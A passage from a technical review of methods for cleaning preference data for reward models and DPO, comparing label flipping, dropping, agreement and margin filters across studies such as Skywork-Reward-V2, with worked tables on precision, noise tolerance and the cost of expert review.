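The studies compare flipping with different baselines. Xu and colleagues found that flipping suspect labels works better than keeping them, while Yeh and Li found that dropping the pairs usually works better than flipping. Both findings can be true of the same pairs, as in the example where 60% of the flagged labels were wrong.

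The datasets also differ. The favourable results for flipping, including the Fudan group's with the lowest-margin pairs, come mostly from HH-RLHF, whose labels are unusually noisy. HelpSteer2's builders had already removed many disputed pairs, so a pair flagged as mislabelled there is more likely to be correct. All five flipping methods in PrefCleanBench lowered the average reward on HelpSteer2 by at least 1 point. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where the prompts are harmful by design, many pairs may have two bad responses, as in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

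Whether dropping or flipping works better also depends on how strictly a method flags pairs. On HH-RLHF, flipping the labels that all six models opposed gave a higher average reward than dropping those pairs (6.842 against 6.278). When opposition from a simple majority was enough to flag a pair, dropping was better (7.287 against 7.010). These results fit the explanation that unanimous opposition mostly finds mislabelled pairs, while a majority also picks up hard pairs and bad prompts, but single runs can't establish this.

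A builder can estimate the share of flagged pairs with wrong labels by having trusted people review 100 of them at random, with "both are bad" and "no clear winner" as possible answers. If the reviewers find 70 wrong labels, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 61% to 79%. Flipping would then almost certainly fix more labels than it breaks, but dropping would still leave a higher share of correct labels if 90% of the unflagged labels are right.

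## How much reward models gain

PrefCleanBench grades a filter by the quality of the language model trained on the filtered data. A more direct test is the accuracy of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, and random guessing gets 50%. Errors in the test labels hide part of any improvement. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, a model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly will appear to rank 65% correctly, and a real gain of 5 points will look like 3.

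Researchers often filter the test pairs too, which can make a filter look better than it is. If a reward model ranks 90% of easy pairs and 55% of hard pairs correctly, removing 200 of the 300 hard pairs from the test set would be expected to raise its measured accuracy even though the model hasn't changed.

| Test set | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Ranked correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
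| Unfiltered | 700 | 300 | 795 | 79.5% |
| Filtered | 700 | 100 | 685 | 85.6% |

Accuracy rises by 6 points even though the model is the same. If a builder filters the training and test pairs together and compares the result with an older figure for unfiltered data, those 6 points will look like a benefit of cleaner training data.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on training chat characters for a social app, compares reward models trained with and without filtering by agreement. Three annotators labelled each pair. The researchers trained one model on only the unanimous pairs and another on all the pairs, using one of each pair's three labels, picked at random. They built two test sets in the same ways.

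| Training data | Accuracy, one random label per test pair | Accuracy, unanimous test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All pairs, one random label each | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Comparing the baseline's score on the first test set with the unanimous-trained model's score on the second gives an apparent gain of 11.9 points. Of these, 7.8 come from the change of test set and 4.0 from training (the sum is off by 0.1 because of rounding). None come from the filter, because training on all the pairs worked at least as well.

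The researchers conclude that progress is visible only on unanimous test pairs, since the trained models barely beat the baseline on the noisier set. This is a good reason to test on unanimous pairs, but such a test can't show how a model handles pairs that annotators disagreed on. The researchers also warn that their labels measure how engaging a response is, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. They report neither subset sizes nor repeated runs. Filtered test sets are common. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that judge several kinds of media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators disagreed.

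A fair test also needs a reward model trained on a random subset of the same size as the filtered one. Without it, nobody can separate the effect of choosing better pairs from the effect of using fewer pairs, which usually also means fewer training steps. The test labels should come from people or programs that were not used in the filtering. If the reward model that filtered the training pairs also labels the test pairs, a new model can score well by copying the first model's mistakes. The gains are often small, so the comparison needs repeated runs. On 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points, and variation between training runs adds to that.

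### The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe what is probably the largest filtering effort with published details. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their best model trained on the kept pairs averages 85.8 on seven benchmarks, 12 points higher than the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters.

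The first stage covers about a million pairs in eight rounds, starting from an earlier Skywork dataset of 80,000. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by judges, and choose the version that is most accurate on pairs labelled by people.
2. Find human-labelled pairs that this model ranks wrongly or with little confidence, and retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool. A wrongly ranked pair brings in up to eight new ones, but a pair whose label the model gives a 90% probability brings in only one.
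3. Show the new pairs to several judges, together with similar pairs that people have labelled, and combine the judges' repeated votes into a label.

People also label more pairs in each round. They must check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They can consult other models too, but they make the final judgment. They start with pairs tagged as objective and uncontroversial, and discard any they cannot decide. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

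The second stage processes the remaining pairs, about 39 million, without further human labelling. The current best reward model calculates the probability of each recorded label, and the pair stays if that probability is above 50%. This is the same as keeping pairs whose signed score margin is above zero, so labels with probabilities of 51% and 99% both pass. When the model disagrees with a label, the judges decide, again using human-labelled examples.

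A further check uses a "gold" reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair passes if its label matches the preference of the gold model and that of either the judges or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labelling.

### Where the gains came from

In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data did not improve the reward model. Adding curated pairs raised the score steadily, with the largest gains in the second stage.

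Looking more closely at the first round, Liu and colleagues found that filtering the new pairs with judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the judges similar human-labelled examples raised it by 0.9. The paper is inconsistent about the baseline for the last two figures, so they shouldn't be added up. The filtered sets were smaller than the uncurated one, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare them with a random subset of the same size.

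A gain of 0.1 points is too small to be meaningful here. In another experiment, the researchers first trained reward models on three comparable subsets of the data, before any curation, and the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The same annotators then curated each subset under different conditions.

| What the annotators could use | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
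| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The first row is ordinary preference annotation, and its gain is no larger than the difference between subsets. Most of the improvement came from giving annotators more information and better tools, which a filter that only counts existing votes does not provide.

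In an appendix, Liu and colleagues repeated the eight rounds without human-labelled examples, using only the current reward model and the judges to filter the data. This gives the clearest estimate of what filtering contributed.

| Training data | Seed | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Automatic filter | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Automatic filter, plus flipped discards | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
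| Human-guided filter | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided filter, plus flipped discards | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

By round eight, automatic filtering had added 2.0 points, human guidance another 4.8, and discarded pairs with their labels flipped a further 4.0. The automatic filter beat uncurated data at the seed stage and in all eight rounds, by 0.9 to 3.0 points, so its gain is probably real. But human labels may have contributed to it, because the description suggests that the reward models that did the filtering came from the main pipeline, where human labels had helped to select them. The researchers did not extend this comparison to the second stage, which has most of the data.

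Flipping helped in every round of the human-guided pipeline, but lowered the score in seven of the nine automatic comparisons. A test in another appendix, on the second-stage filter, may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues had people judge random samples of the pairs that different reward models would keep or flip.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agree with the kept labels | People agree with the flips |
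|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Current best model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Current best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

With the two older models, flipped labels are correct less often than kept ones (60% vs. 71%), so adding them lowers label precision. With the best and gold models together, flipped labels are correct more often (92% vs. 86%). When the researchers added flipped pairs to the 26 million they had kept, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The added pairs also gave the model more training data, so the gain could come from better labels, more data, or both.

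The human check supports the filter's labels, though Liu and colleagues give no sample sizes. They did not train reward models on the same pool with and without the second-stage filter, so they did not measure how much it improved the models.

### When the filter shares the model's errors

Keeping only pairs where the current reward model agrees with the label can preserve that model's errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, the filter keeps 640 correct labels and 40 wrong ones, for a label precision of 94%. If the model is wrong on the same 200 pairs, perhaps because both it and the annotators favoured longer answers, the filter keeps every pair and precision stays at 80%.

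The model could learn most from correct labels that contradict its predictions, and this rule sends those labels for another check. If the judges share the model's bias, they will reject them.

The gold model offers some protection because its training labels come from careful human work. But it is not fully independent, because Liu and colleagues used human-labelled pairs to train it, to select the best reward model and to guide the judges. A mistake common among their annotators (fewer than 20 people) could therefore pass every check.

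RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores better content higher when the writing style varies. In its hardest condition, the new 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5, while the earlier Skywork model of the same size scored 49.3. The pipeline therefore did not simply reproduce the old model's bias toward certain styles, though it may have preserved other errors.

The benchmarks may still overstate how well the method works. Liu and colleagues noticed that many test pairs have an obvious winner, which they suspect partly explains why training on clear preferences helped so much. Their annotators had also started with the clearest pairs. On an internal test set with human labels, the new model matched people's choices 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

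### How much noise reward models tolerate

Filtering helps less if reward models can learn from noisy labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested this by reversing random labels in four public datasets. It reported that the performance of reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters changed little until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed. With 30% reversed, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy.

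Those percentages make the results look better than they are, because a model can get 50% accuracy by guessing. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing would retain 71% of it. Llama2-7B had the worst result, keeping 78.9% of its peak on HH-RLHF. With a peak of 70%, its accuracy would fall to 55%, leaving about a quarter of its original lead over guessing. The best results, around 95%, would leave about four fifths of that lead.

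Randomly reversing preference labels does limited damage because it shrinks the best-fitting score margin but rarely changes its sign. Shen and colleagues saw this when they added noise and their models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5.

Later work broadly agrees. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones, many of which are correct by chance. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced, and to 75.7% when half were. The losses were larger on difficult chat prompts and reasoning. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noise-free values, but the scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted. The researchers suspect that noisy labels require more data before the trend becomes clear.

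Accuracy can also understate the damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF and trained an 86-million-parameter model five times and a 2-billion-parameter model three times at each noise level. In the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points but changed which response scored higher on 11% of the test pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out because some corrected errors and others introduced them. The average score margin on the test pairs halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

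Wu also used these reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking among responses shrank as label noise increased and disappeared when half the labels were reversed. The models trained on noisy labels still gave their chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Smaller margins alone cannot explain the reduced benefit, because picking the highest score depends only on the ranking. A filter may therefore be useful even if it barely changes test accuracy. This fits the finding by Lin and colleagues that margin filtering improved language models without making reward models more accurate.

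Errors that follow a pattern are harder to tolerate than random ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* made the chance of a reversed label depend on features of the pair, such as length, and the accuracy of ordinary DPO fell sharply as reversals became more common. In Wu's experiments, reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact. Wu's result is surprising because, in the Fudan group's experiment, a reward model learned almost nothing from pairs with margins near zero, so reversing them should do little harm. The result needs replication before anyone designs a filter around it.

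*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found in simulations that noisier comparisons led to worse reward models, and suggested that builders may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. None of these experiments tested a filter, though. A real filter removes correct labels along with wrong ones, so the harm from added noise shows only how much a perfect filter could recover.

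On pairs that divide people almost evenly, n labels with a random error rate of e carry about as much information as (1 − 2e)²n clean labels. A thousand labels with 20% errors are therefore roughly equivalent to 360 clean ones. The table compares two filters applied to those thousand labels.

| Treatment | Labels kept | Error rate | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 20% | 360 |
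| Imperfect filter | 600 | 10% | 384 |
| Perfect filter | 800 | 0% | 800 |

The imperfect filter halves the error rate but increases the information by only 7%, because it also discards 260 correct labels. The perfect filter more than doubles the information. Shen and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset where extra data helped most. At that rate, the imperfect filter would raise accuracy by less than 0.5% and the perfect one by about 3% to 5%. Removing errors that follow a pattern could help more than this formula implies.

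### Filtered pairs against random pairs

Few published tests compare filtered pairs with a random subset of the same size, and even fewer isolate the effect of agreement between annotators or judges. The margin-filtering study by Lin and colleagues included a random subset for comparison. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a paper on a small judge model, compared random subsets with subsets of the same size selected by a reward model, for example 20,000 examples each. Filtering helped a lot on some datasets and much less on others.

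In a related test, Shen and colleagues kept the pairs whose two responses differed most in meaning, as measured by a text-similarity model. The 350-million-parameter reward model often performed better when trained on these pairs than on a random sample of the same size, but the choice made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more.

Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of agreement itself in *RA-DPO*. They trained models to decide whether social media posts were sexist, using one dataset with six annotators per post (EXIST) and another with three (EDOS). For each post, they made a preference pair with the majority's answer as chosen and the opposite answer as rejected. They ranked the pairs mainly by annotator agreement, then compared DPO training on a highly ranked subset with DPO training on a random one. The scores are F1, a measure of classification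 performance from 0 to 1, averaged over the two classes.

| Model and dataset | Share of pairs kept | Selected by agreement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, EXIST | 50% | 0.819 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 3B, EXIST | 30% | 0.530 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3B, EXIST | 30% | 0.574 | 0.575 |
| Qwen 3B, EDOS | 30% | 0.698 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3B, EDOS | 30% | 0.656 | 0.648 |

None of the five differences between the filtered and random subsets is statistically significant, and the random subset scored higher in two. Without the random subset for comparison, the filter would have looked impressive, because GPT-4o trained on the top 30% of EXIST pairs, which were all unanimous, scored 0.821, the same as when it trained on the full set.

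These subsets may have been large enough for any reasonable selection to work, so the researchers repeated the test on EXIST with only 554 pairs, a size at which performance was still well short of the full-data result. Unanimous pairs did worse than random ones on Llama (0.512 against 0.543, p = 0.03) and about the same on Qwen (0.528 against 0.533). The gap on Llama disappeared when the researchers selected pairs within each level of agreement, so that the subset had the same mix of unanimous and split votes as the full data.

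However, training GPT-4o only on the 665 posts with a three-to-three vote lowered its score to 0.653, from 0.724 with no training. The labels on these posts are arbitrary, so this is roughly the effect we would expect from training on random labels. The task is also simpler than the one most reward models face, since the two responses are always yes and no. Annotators can disagree about longer responses for many more reasons, so agreement might be a better or a worse guide to which of those pairs are worth keeping.

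## What is lost when hard pairs are dropped

Agreement between judges and a wide score margin both show that a pair was easy to decide. Easy pairs usually have the right label, but judges can find a pair easy for a bad reason. If they all favour long answers or neat bullet points, they will agree and give wide margins whenever one response is much longer or neater. They are more likely to disagree when the better response is short and plain, and the filter then drops the pair.

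*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for the consistency of judges, reports that annotators chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers. Longer answers are often better, so bias does not account for the whole figure. Suppose the longer response is better in exactly half the pairs, and each judge chooses correctly 90% of the time when the longer response is better but guesses at random when the shorter one is. One judge then chooses the longer response in 70% of pairs. Three such judges with independent errors all agree on 49% of pairs, and they choose the longer response in 87% of those. Label precision also rises from 70% to 87%, so the filter looks successful even though it strengthens the bias toward longer responses.

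No published work seems to measure how an agreement filter changes response length or style. A builder can check length in a few minutes by counting how often the label favours the longer response before and after filtering. Forcing the lengths to match is not a complete fix. Bellibatlu and colleagues balanced lengths in an earlier build of their benchmark and found that this replaced a length bias with a difference in difficulty.

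Filters do not always remove the pairs people find hard. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a paper on preference data for testing judges of AI agents, three annotators marked each of 150 choices as a guess, a leaning or certain. They agreed more on the 41 pairs where all three were certain than on the rest (Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.545 and 0.270 respectively). But neither of the two judges used as filters kept significantly more confident pairs than it removed (p = 1.000 and p = 0.172). A sample of 150 could easily miss a modest effect.

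Whether judges may call a tie also affects which pairs a filter removes. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a paper on a model that reorders product search results, had judges from several model families compare products ranked next to each other. The filter kept 10,511 of 23,000 pairs. Of the 12,489 it discarded, 12,350 were unanimous ties, and the judges named different products on the other 139. If three judges had been forced to guess on those ties, they would have agreed on about a quarter by chance, adding some 3,000 arbitrary labels to the kept data. Even a unanimous tie is ambiguous, because the products may be equally good or the judges may all have missed the difference.

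### Judges worse than chance

A stricter threshold improves labels only if the judges are right more than half the time. They may be right less often on subtle errors, for example when the response with the error is also the more fluent one. If each judge is right 40% of the time, each additional vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

| Rule (p = 0.4, independent judges) | Coverage | Label precision |
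|---|---|---|
| One judge | 100% | 40.0% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 35.2% |
| All three | 28.0% | 22.9% |
| All five | 8.8% | 11.6% |

If judges mislabel most pairs in a set, a builder who knew this could make most of the labels correct by flipping them all. But such pairs are usually mixed into a larger dataset on which the judges do well. For example, judges who are right on 90% of 800 ordinary pairs and 40% of 200 subtle ones are right on 80% of the full dataset, and that overall figure doesn't show that most labels on the subtle pairs are wrong.

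| | Ordinary pairs | Subtle pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, one judge | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Pairs kept by a unanimous filter | 584 | 56 | 640 |
| Precision after the filter | 99.9% | 22.9% | 93.1% |

Filtering raises overall precision by 13 points, but nearly all of the 44 remaining wrong labels are on subtle pairs. A reward model trained on the filtered data has few examples of subtle errors to learn from, and most of those are labeled in favor of the response with the error.

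Judges do sometimes score below 50% accuracy. Two of the three judges in the SURE study did so on faithfulness, at least according to the benchmark's labels. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026; not the Skywork-Reward-V2 group) tested 19 models on 160 pairs of long research reports, matched for length and close in quality. Three models scored below 50%, and the lowest, at 38.8%, was nearly three standard errors below chance. These were small models made for ordinary chat, so a builder would not choose them for this job. The stronger judges also made mistakes that a committee could share, some because they used the wrong criteria or lacked recent knowledge.

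### The case for dropping hard pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some correctly labelled pairs are too difficult for a given model, and that training on them makes it worse. They measure difficulty with copies of the model they want to train:

1. Split the pairs into two random halves and train one copy on each half with DPO.
2. Use each copy to calculate the DPO loss on the half it has not seen.
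3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.

A pair with a high average loss counts as difficult. Ranking pairs by average loss closely matched ranking them by a slower measure, the number of training steps a model needs before it reliably separates the two responses (correlations of about 0.93). Models also learned the pairs in much the same order when the researchers changed the random seed and the training data.

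The filter kept the easiest 50% of pairs in UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, suspect labels flipped | 15.4% | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B, easiest half | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
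| Llama-3-8B, all pairs | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, suspect labels flipped | 19.1% | 15.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, easiest half | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

The abstract's gain of "9–16%" refers to the raw win rate. When response length is controlled for, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They also took the results for ordinary DPO from another paper, so the training set-ups may differ. Their own controlled runs, which used one training recipe per model, are better evidence. In these runs, training on the easy pairs gave better results than training on the full data, on four models and two datasets. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs. They did not train on a random half of the data for comparison.

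To test whether the difficult pairs are just mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the most difficult 40%. They saw no improvement and conclude that label noise is not the main cause. The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because flipping labels beats keeping them only when more than half are wrong. Flipping would also have brought no improvement if 40% of those labels were wrong.

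The loss suggests that the hard pairs are a mixed group. If the copies favor neither response, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. A much higher loss requires copies that strongly favor the rejected response, which happens when the label is wrong or the model misjudges the pair. The paper's examples fit this. Around the 60% mark, where performance started to decline, the labels are right but the tasks are hard, such as adding 62,944,725 to a fifteen-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. One pair at the top of the ranking appears mislabeled, since the chosen response talks enthusiastically about the World Cup without picking any of the listed answers, while the rejected response answers "Yes".

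In the three easiest pairs, by contrast, each rejected response is written in the voice of an excited toddler, with giggling and bouncing, and the chosen one is written plainly. A model can get these pairs right by learning to avoid that one silly style.

### Model size and lost skills

Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, adding pairs from easy to difficult, and fitted a curve to find where performance peaked. The best share to keep was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. If that trend continued, a model of about 70 billion parameters would not need to drop any pairs, but three points from one model family are a poor basis for extrapolation. The 7-billion model also benefited less from the 3-billion model's ranking of the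 pairs than from its own. Unlike a filter for wrong labels, a difficulty filter therefore needs to be recalculated for each new model.

Training on only the easier pairs lowered mathematics scores, a loss that chat benchmarks don't measure. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Keeping the easiest 60% brought the score back to 28.6%. The other three models also scored lower than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop both to the loss of difficult mathematical pairs and to formatting, since the Mistral model often gave the correct answer in a conversational style that the test does not accept.

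*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) provides evidence for dropping pairs when training a reward model, instead of when using DPO. In simulated reinforcement learning, training the reward model only on "robust" pairs led to a better language model than training it on the full dataset. As in Gao's work, the dropped pairs may have been mislabelled, hard or both.

### Selective DPO in a text-recognition project

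Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, cite Gao and colleagues in support of their own filter. They were training small models to transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. For each page they had five transcriptions, which a judge scored from 0 to 1,000 on each of four criteria, and they compared every transcription with every other. The filter used the average of the four scores:

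| Better transcription's score | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 800 | Discard the pair |
| 800 to 899 | Keep it if the gap is at least 400 |
| 900 or more | Keep it if the gap is at least 200 |

After further quality checks, 49,170 of 237,260 pairs (21%) remained. This filter selects pairs by response quality and margin. It doesn't measure how difficult they are for the model being trained, so Gao's results don't show whether it works.

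Under this rule, a transcription must lose 800 points in total across the four criteria to fall 200 points behind on average. A transcription that misread one digit in a legal document would lose far fewer, so the margin filter would almost certainly drop a pair that contrasted it with a perfect transcription.

DPO on the filtered pairs mainly fixed gross failures. On the project's 496-page benchmark, the number of pages on which the model got stuck repeating text fell from 5 to 2 for the larger of the two final models and from 8 to 1 for the smaller. Quality scores, measured before the models were compressed, barely changed (0.928 to 0.927 for the larger and 0.917 to 0.921 for the smaller). One would expect roughly this result from pairs with large gaps, but Cardoso and colleagues did not train on unfiltered pairs, so the filter may not be the reason.

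### The case for keeping them

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that pairs with small margins are bad for DPO. They divided UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings, and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2.

One suspected problem is likelihood displacement. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so a model can lower it by making both responses less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. When the responses are nearly identical, making the rejected one less probable tends to do the same to the preferred one, so the model becomes less likely to write the good response.

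MixDPO, a method from Pang and colleagues, first trains with DPO on the pairs with larger score gaps. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, training the model to imitate the chosen response and ignoring the rejected one. They report better results than DPO on three benchmarks, with the largest gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

This is a good argument for keeping the chosen responses, but a weaker one for keeping the pairs. When a model only imitates the chosen response, a wrong label on a near tie does little harm, because that response is almost as good as the other. But imitation discards the comparison, so the model never learns why one response was slightly better. It also doesn't help train a reward model, which needs both responses.

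Hard pairs can be kept in training but given less influence. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) does this with a margin that adapts to each pair, much like the Fudan group's. Small-margin pairs may also be less harmful than commonly thought, since none of the 84 models that Xiao and colleagues trained ended up worse than its starting point.

### Easy training pairs and close test pairs

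A reward model may train mostly on easy pairs, but later it has to compare close ones. Suppose a prompt has four answers: A and B are good, with A slightly better, and C and D are poor. A strict margin filter keeps the pairs that compare A or B with C or D, but drops the pair of A and B. The reward model learns that A and B are both good but gets no direct information about which is better. After some reinforcement learning, the language model rarely writes answers like C and D, so the reward model mostly has to compare answers like A and B.

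*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. It predicts that a reward model needs both large margins and connectivity, meaning links between its training comparisons and the responses it will be tested on. The researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Connectivity helped explain differences in accuracy that margins alone did not. The researchers compared whole datasets, so their results don't show how much connectivity a filter removes.

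Benchmark builders often keep close pairs on purpose. For DeepResearch RewardBench, Liu and colleagues dropped pairs from one source if the two reports' scores differed by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. The limit was 30 points for the other source, where a single item on the marking scheme could change the score a lot. They also required the two reports' lengths to be within 10% of each other.

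The researchers used the score margin to find difficult pairs, but close pairs have less reliable labels, so they added other checks to decide which labels to trust. In the first source, at least three of four sub-scores had to point the same way as the overall score. In the second, another judge had to confirm the ranking. People who had a PhD or were studying for one then removed cases where their own assessment completely contradicted the label.

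On the resulting 160 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 91.9% and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 68.1%. This shows that high scores on easier benchmarks don't guarantee high scores on close pairs. It doesn't show that the Skywork filter caused the gap, because long research reports also differ from ordinary chat in many other ways. Research on filters can also leave out close cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, for example, excludes items with an evenly split vote from its evaluation.

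### Hard to label or hard to learn

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we distinguish pairs that are hard to label from pairs that are hard for the model to learn. Each cell of the table contains an example.

| | Easy to learn | Hard to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to label** | A plain answer against a giggling one | A correct fifteen-digit sum against a wrong one |
| **Hard to label** | A long answer with a hidden error, when labels usually favour length | A sound proof against one with a subtle gap |

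Capable judges would probably agree on the label for the fifteen-digit sum, since anyone can check it with a calculator, so an agreement filter would keep the pair. Gao's filter might drop it for a small model.

The long answer with a hidden error is more worrying, because both filters can keep the wrong label. If annotators share a bias towards length, they can all prefer the long answer, and the model can have a low loss on that label because it can predict it from the other labels.

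The two kinds of difficulty seem to overlap surprisingly little. Gao and colleagues sorted their pairs into three difficulty levels and compared the score margins from a reward model and from GPT-4. Harder pairs tended to have more negative reward-model margins, but the distributions overlapped so much that margin was a poor guide to difficulty, and response length was no better. A builder therefore can't cite Gao's gains as evidence for a margin filter, or Pang's results as evidence against Gao's method.

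Disagreement remains over pairs that are hard in both ways. Settling it would require getting expert labels for such pairs, training models of several sizes with and without them, and comparing the results, which none of these papers did. Skywork's search for pairs its model gets wrong comes closest. People checked labels on pairs of this kind, and their guidance improved the reward model considerably. This suggests hard pairs are worth learning from when the labels are good, at least for reward models.

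### When to ask an expert

A builder should first measure the judges' accuracy on each type of pair against a small set of trusted labels. Where accuracy is clearly above 50%, more votes or a higher threshold can help. Where it is close to 50% or below, no threshold on those judges' votes will produce good labels, and the builder can either drop the whole category or pay an expert to label it.

In the earlier example, dropping all 200 subtle pairs would leave 584 pairs with almost perfect labels and no examples of subtle errors. An expert who is right 90% of the time would label 180 of the subtle pairs correctly and 20 wrongly. At 45 minutes per pair, the time Goel and colleagues allowed for research plans, this would take 150 hours. The time is justified if catching subtle errors matters most, as in medicine or law. Otherwise, the expert could label a random 50 of the pairs in about 38 hours,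 and these could serve as a test set.

Experts' time is usually better spent reviewing disagreements than ties. At ten minutes each, the 139 conflicts in *ZooWork-ShopRanker* would take 23 hours, while the 12,350 ties would take more than 2,000, and many of the tied products are probably about equally good. Asking annotators whether they were guessing, as *PADMÉ* did, is an easy way to find more pairs for an expert to review. The expert should also see a random sample of unanimous pairs, because disagreement can't reveal errors that all the judges share.

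Expert review can only help if one response is better than the other. If experts given enough time still cannot tell which is better, the pair is a near tie and the builder can drop it. If the label is certain but the pair is too hard for the current model, the builder can leave it out of this training run and keep it for testing or for a larger model.

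## What is lost when contested pairs are dropped

Some people prefer the 53-word answer about gift necklaces and others prefer the 356-word one, but a vote filter treats this difference in taste as if it were a labeling mistake. How much is lost by dropping contested pairs depends first on how much of the disagreement in preference data comes from such differences in taste.

### How often annotators diverge, and why

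Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets for which they had every annotator's vote. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. They picked one or called a tie, and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, annotators had rated each response separately on a five-point scale, so the researchers inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between their two scores. A difference of 1 counted as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

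They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly about it. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Anyone who tried to reproduce the second figure from the main public release of HelpSteer2 would get a lower one, because that release contains only about 10,000 pairs and leaves out those with high disagreement. (The individual votes, including those on the missing pairs, are now available in a separate folder.)

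These rates alone don't show that people's tastes differ, because annotators also make mistakes. If each of four annotators independently mislabeled one clear pair in ten, at least one would dissent on 34% of pairs. To find the causes, the researchers read samples of diverging pairs from both datasets and sorted them into ten categories. The table shows the main categories.

| What the responses differ in | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
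|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
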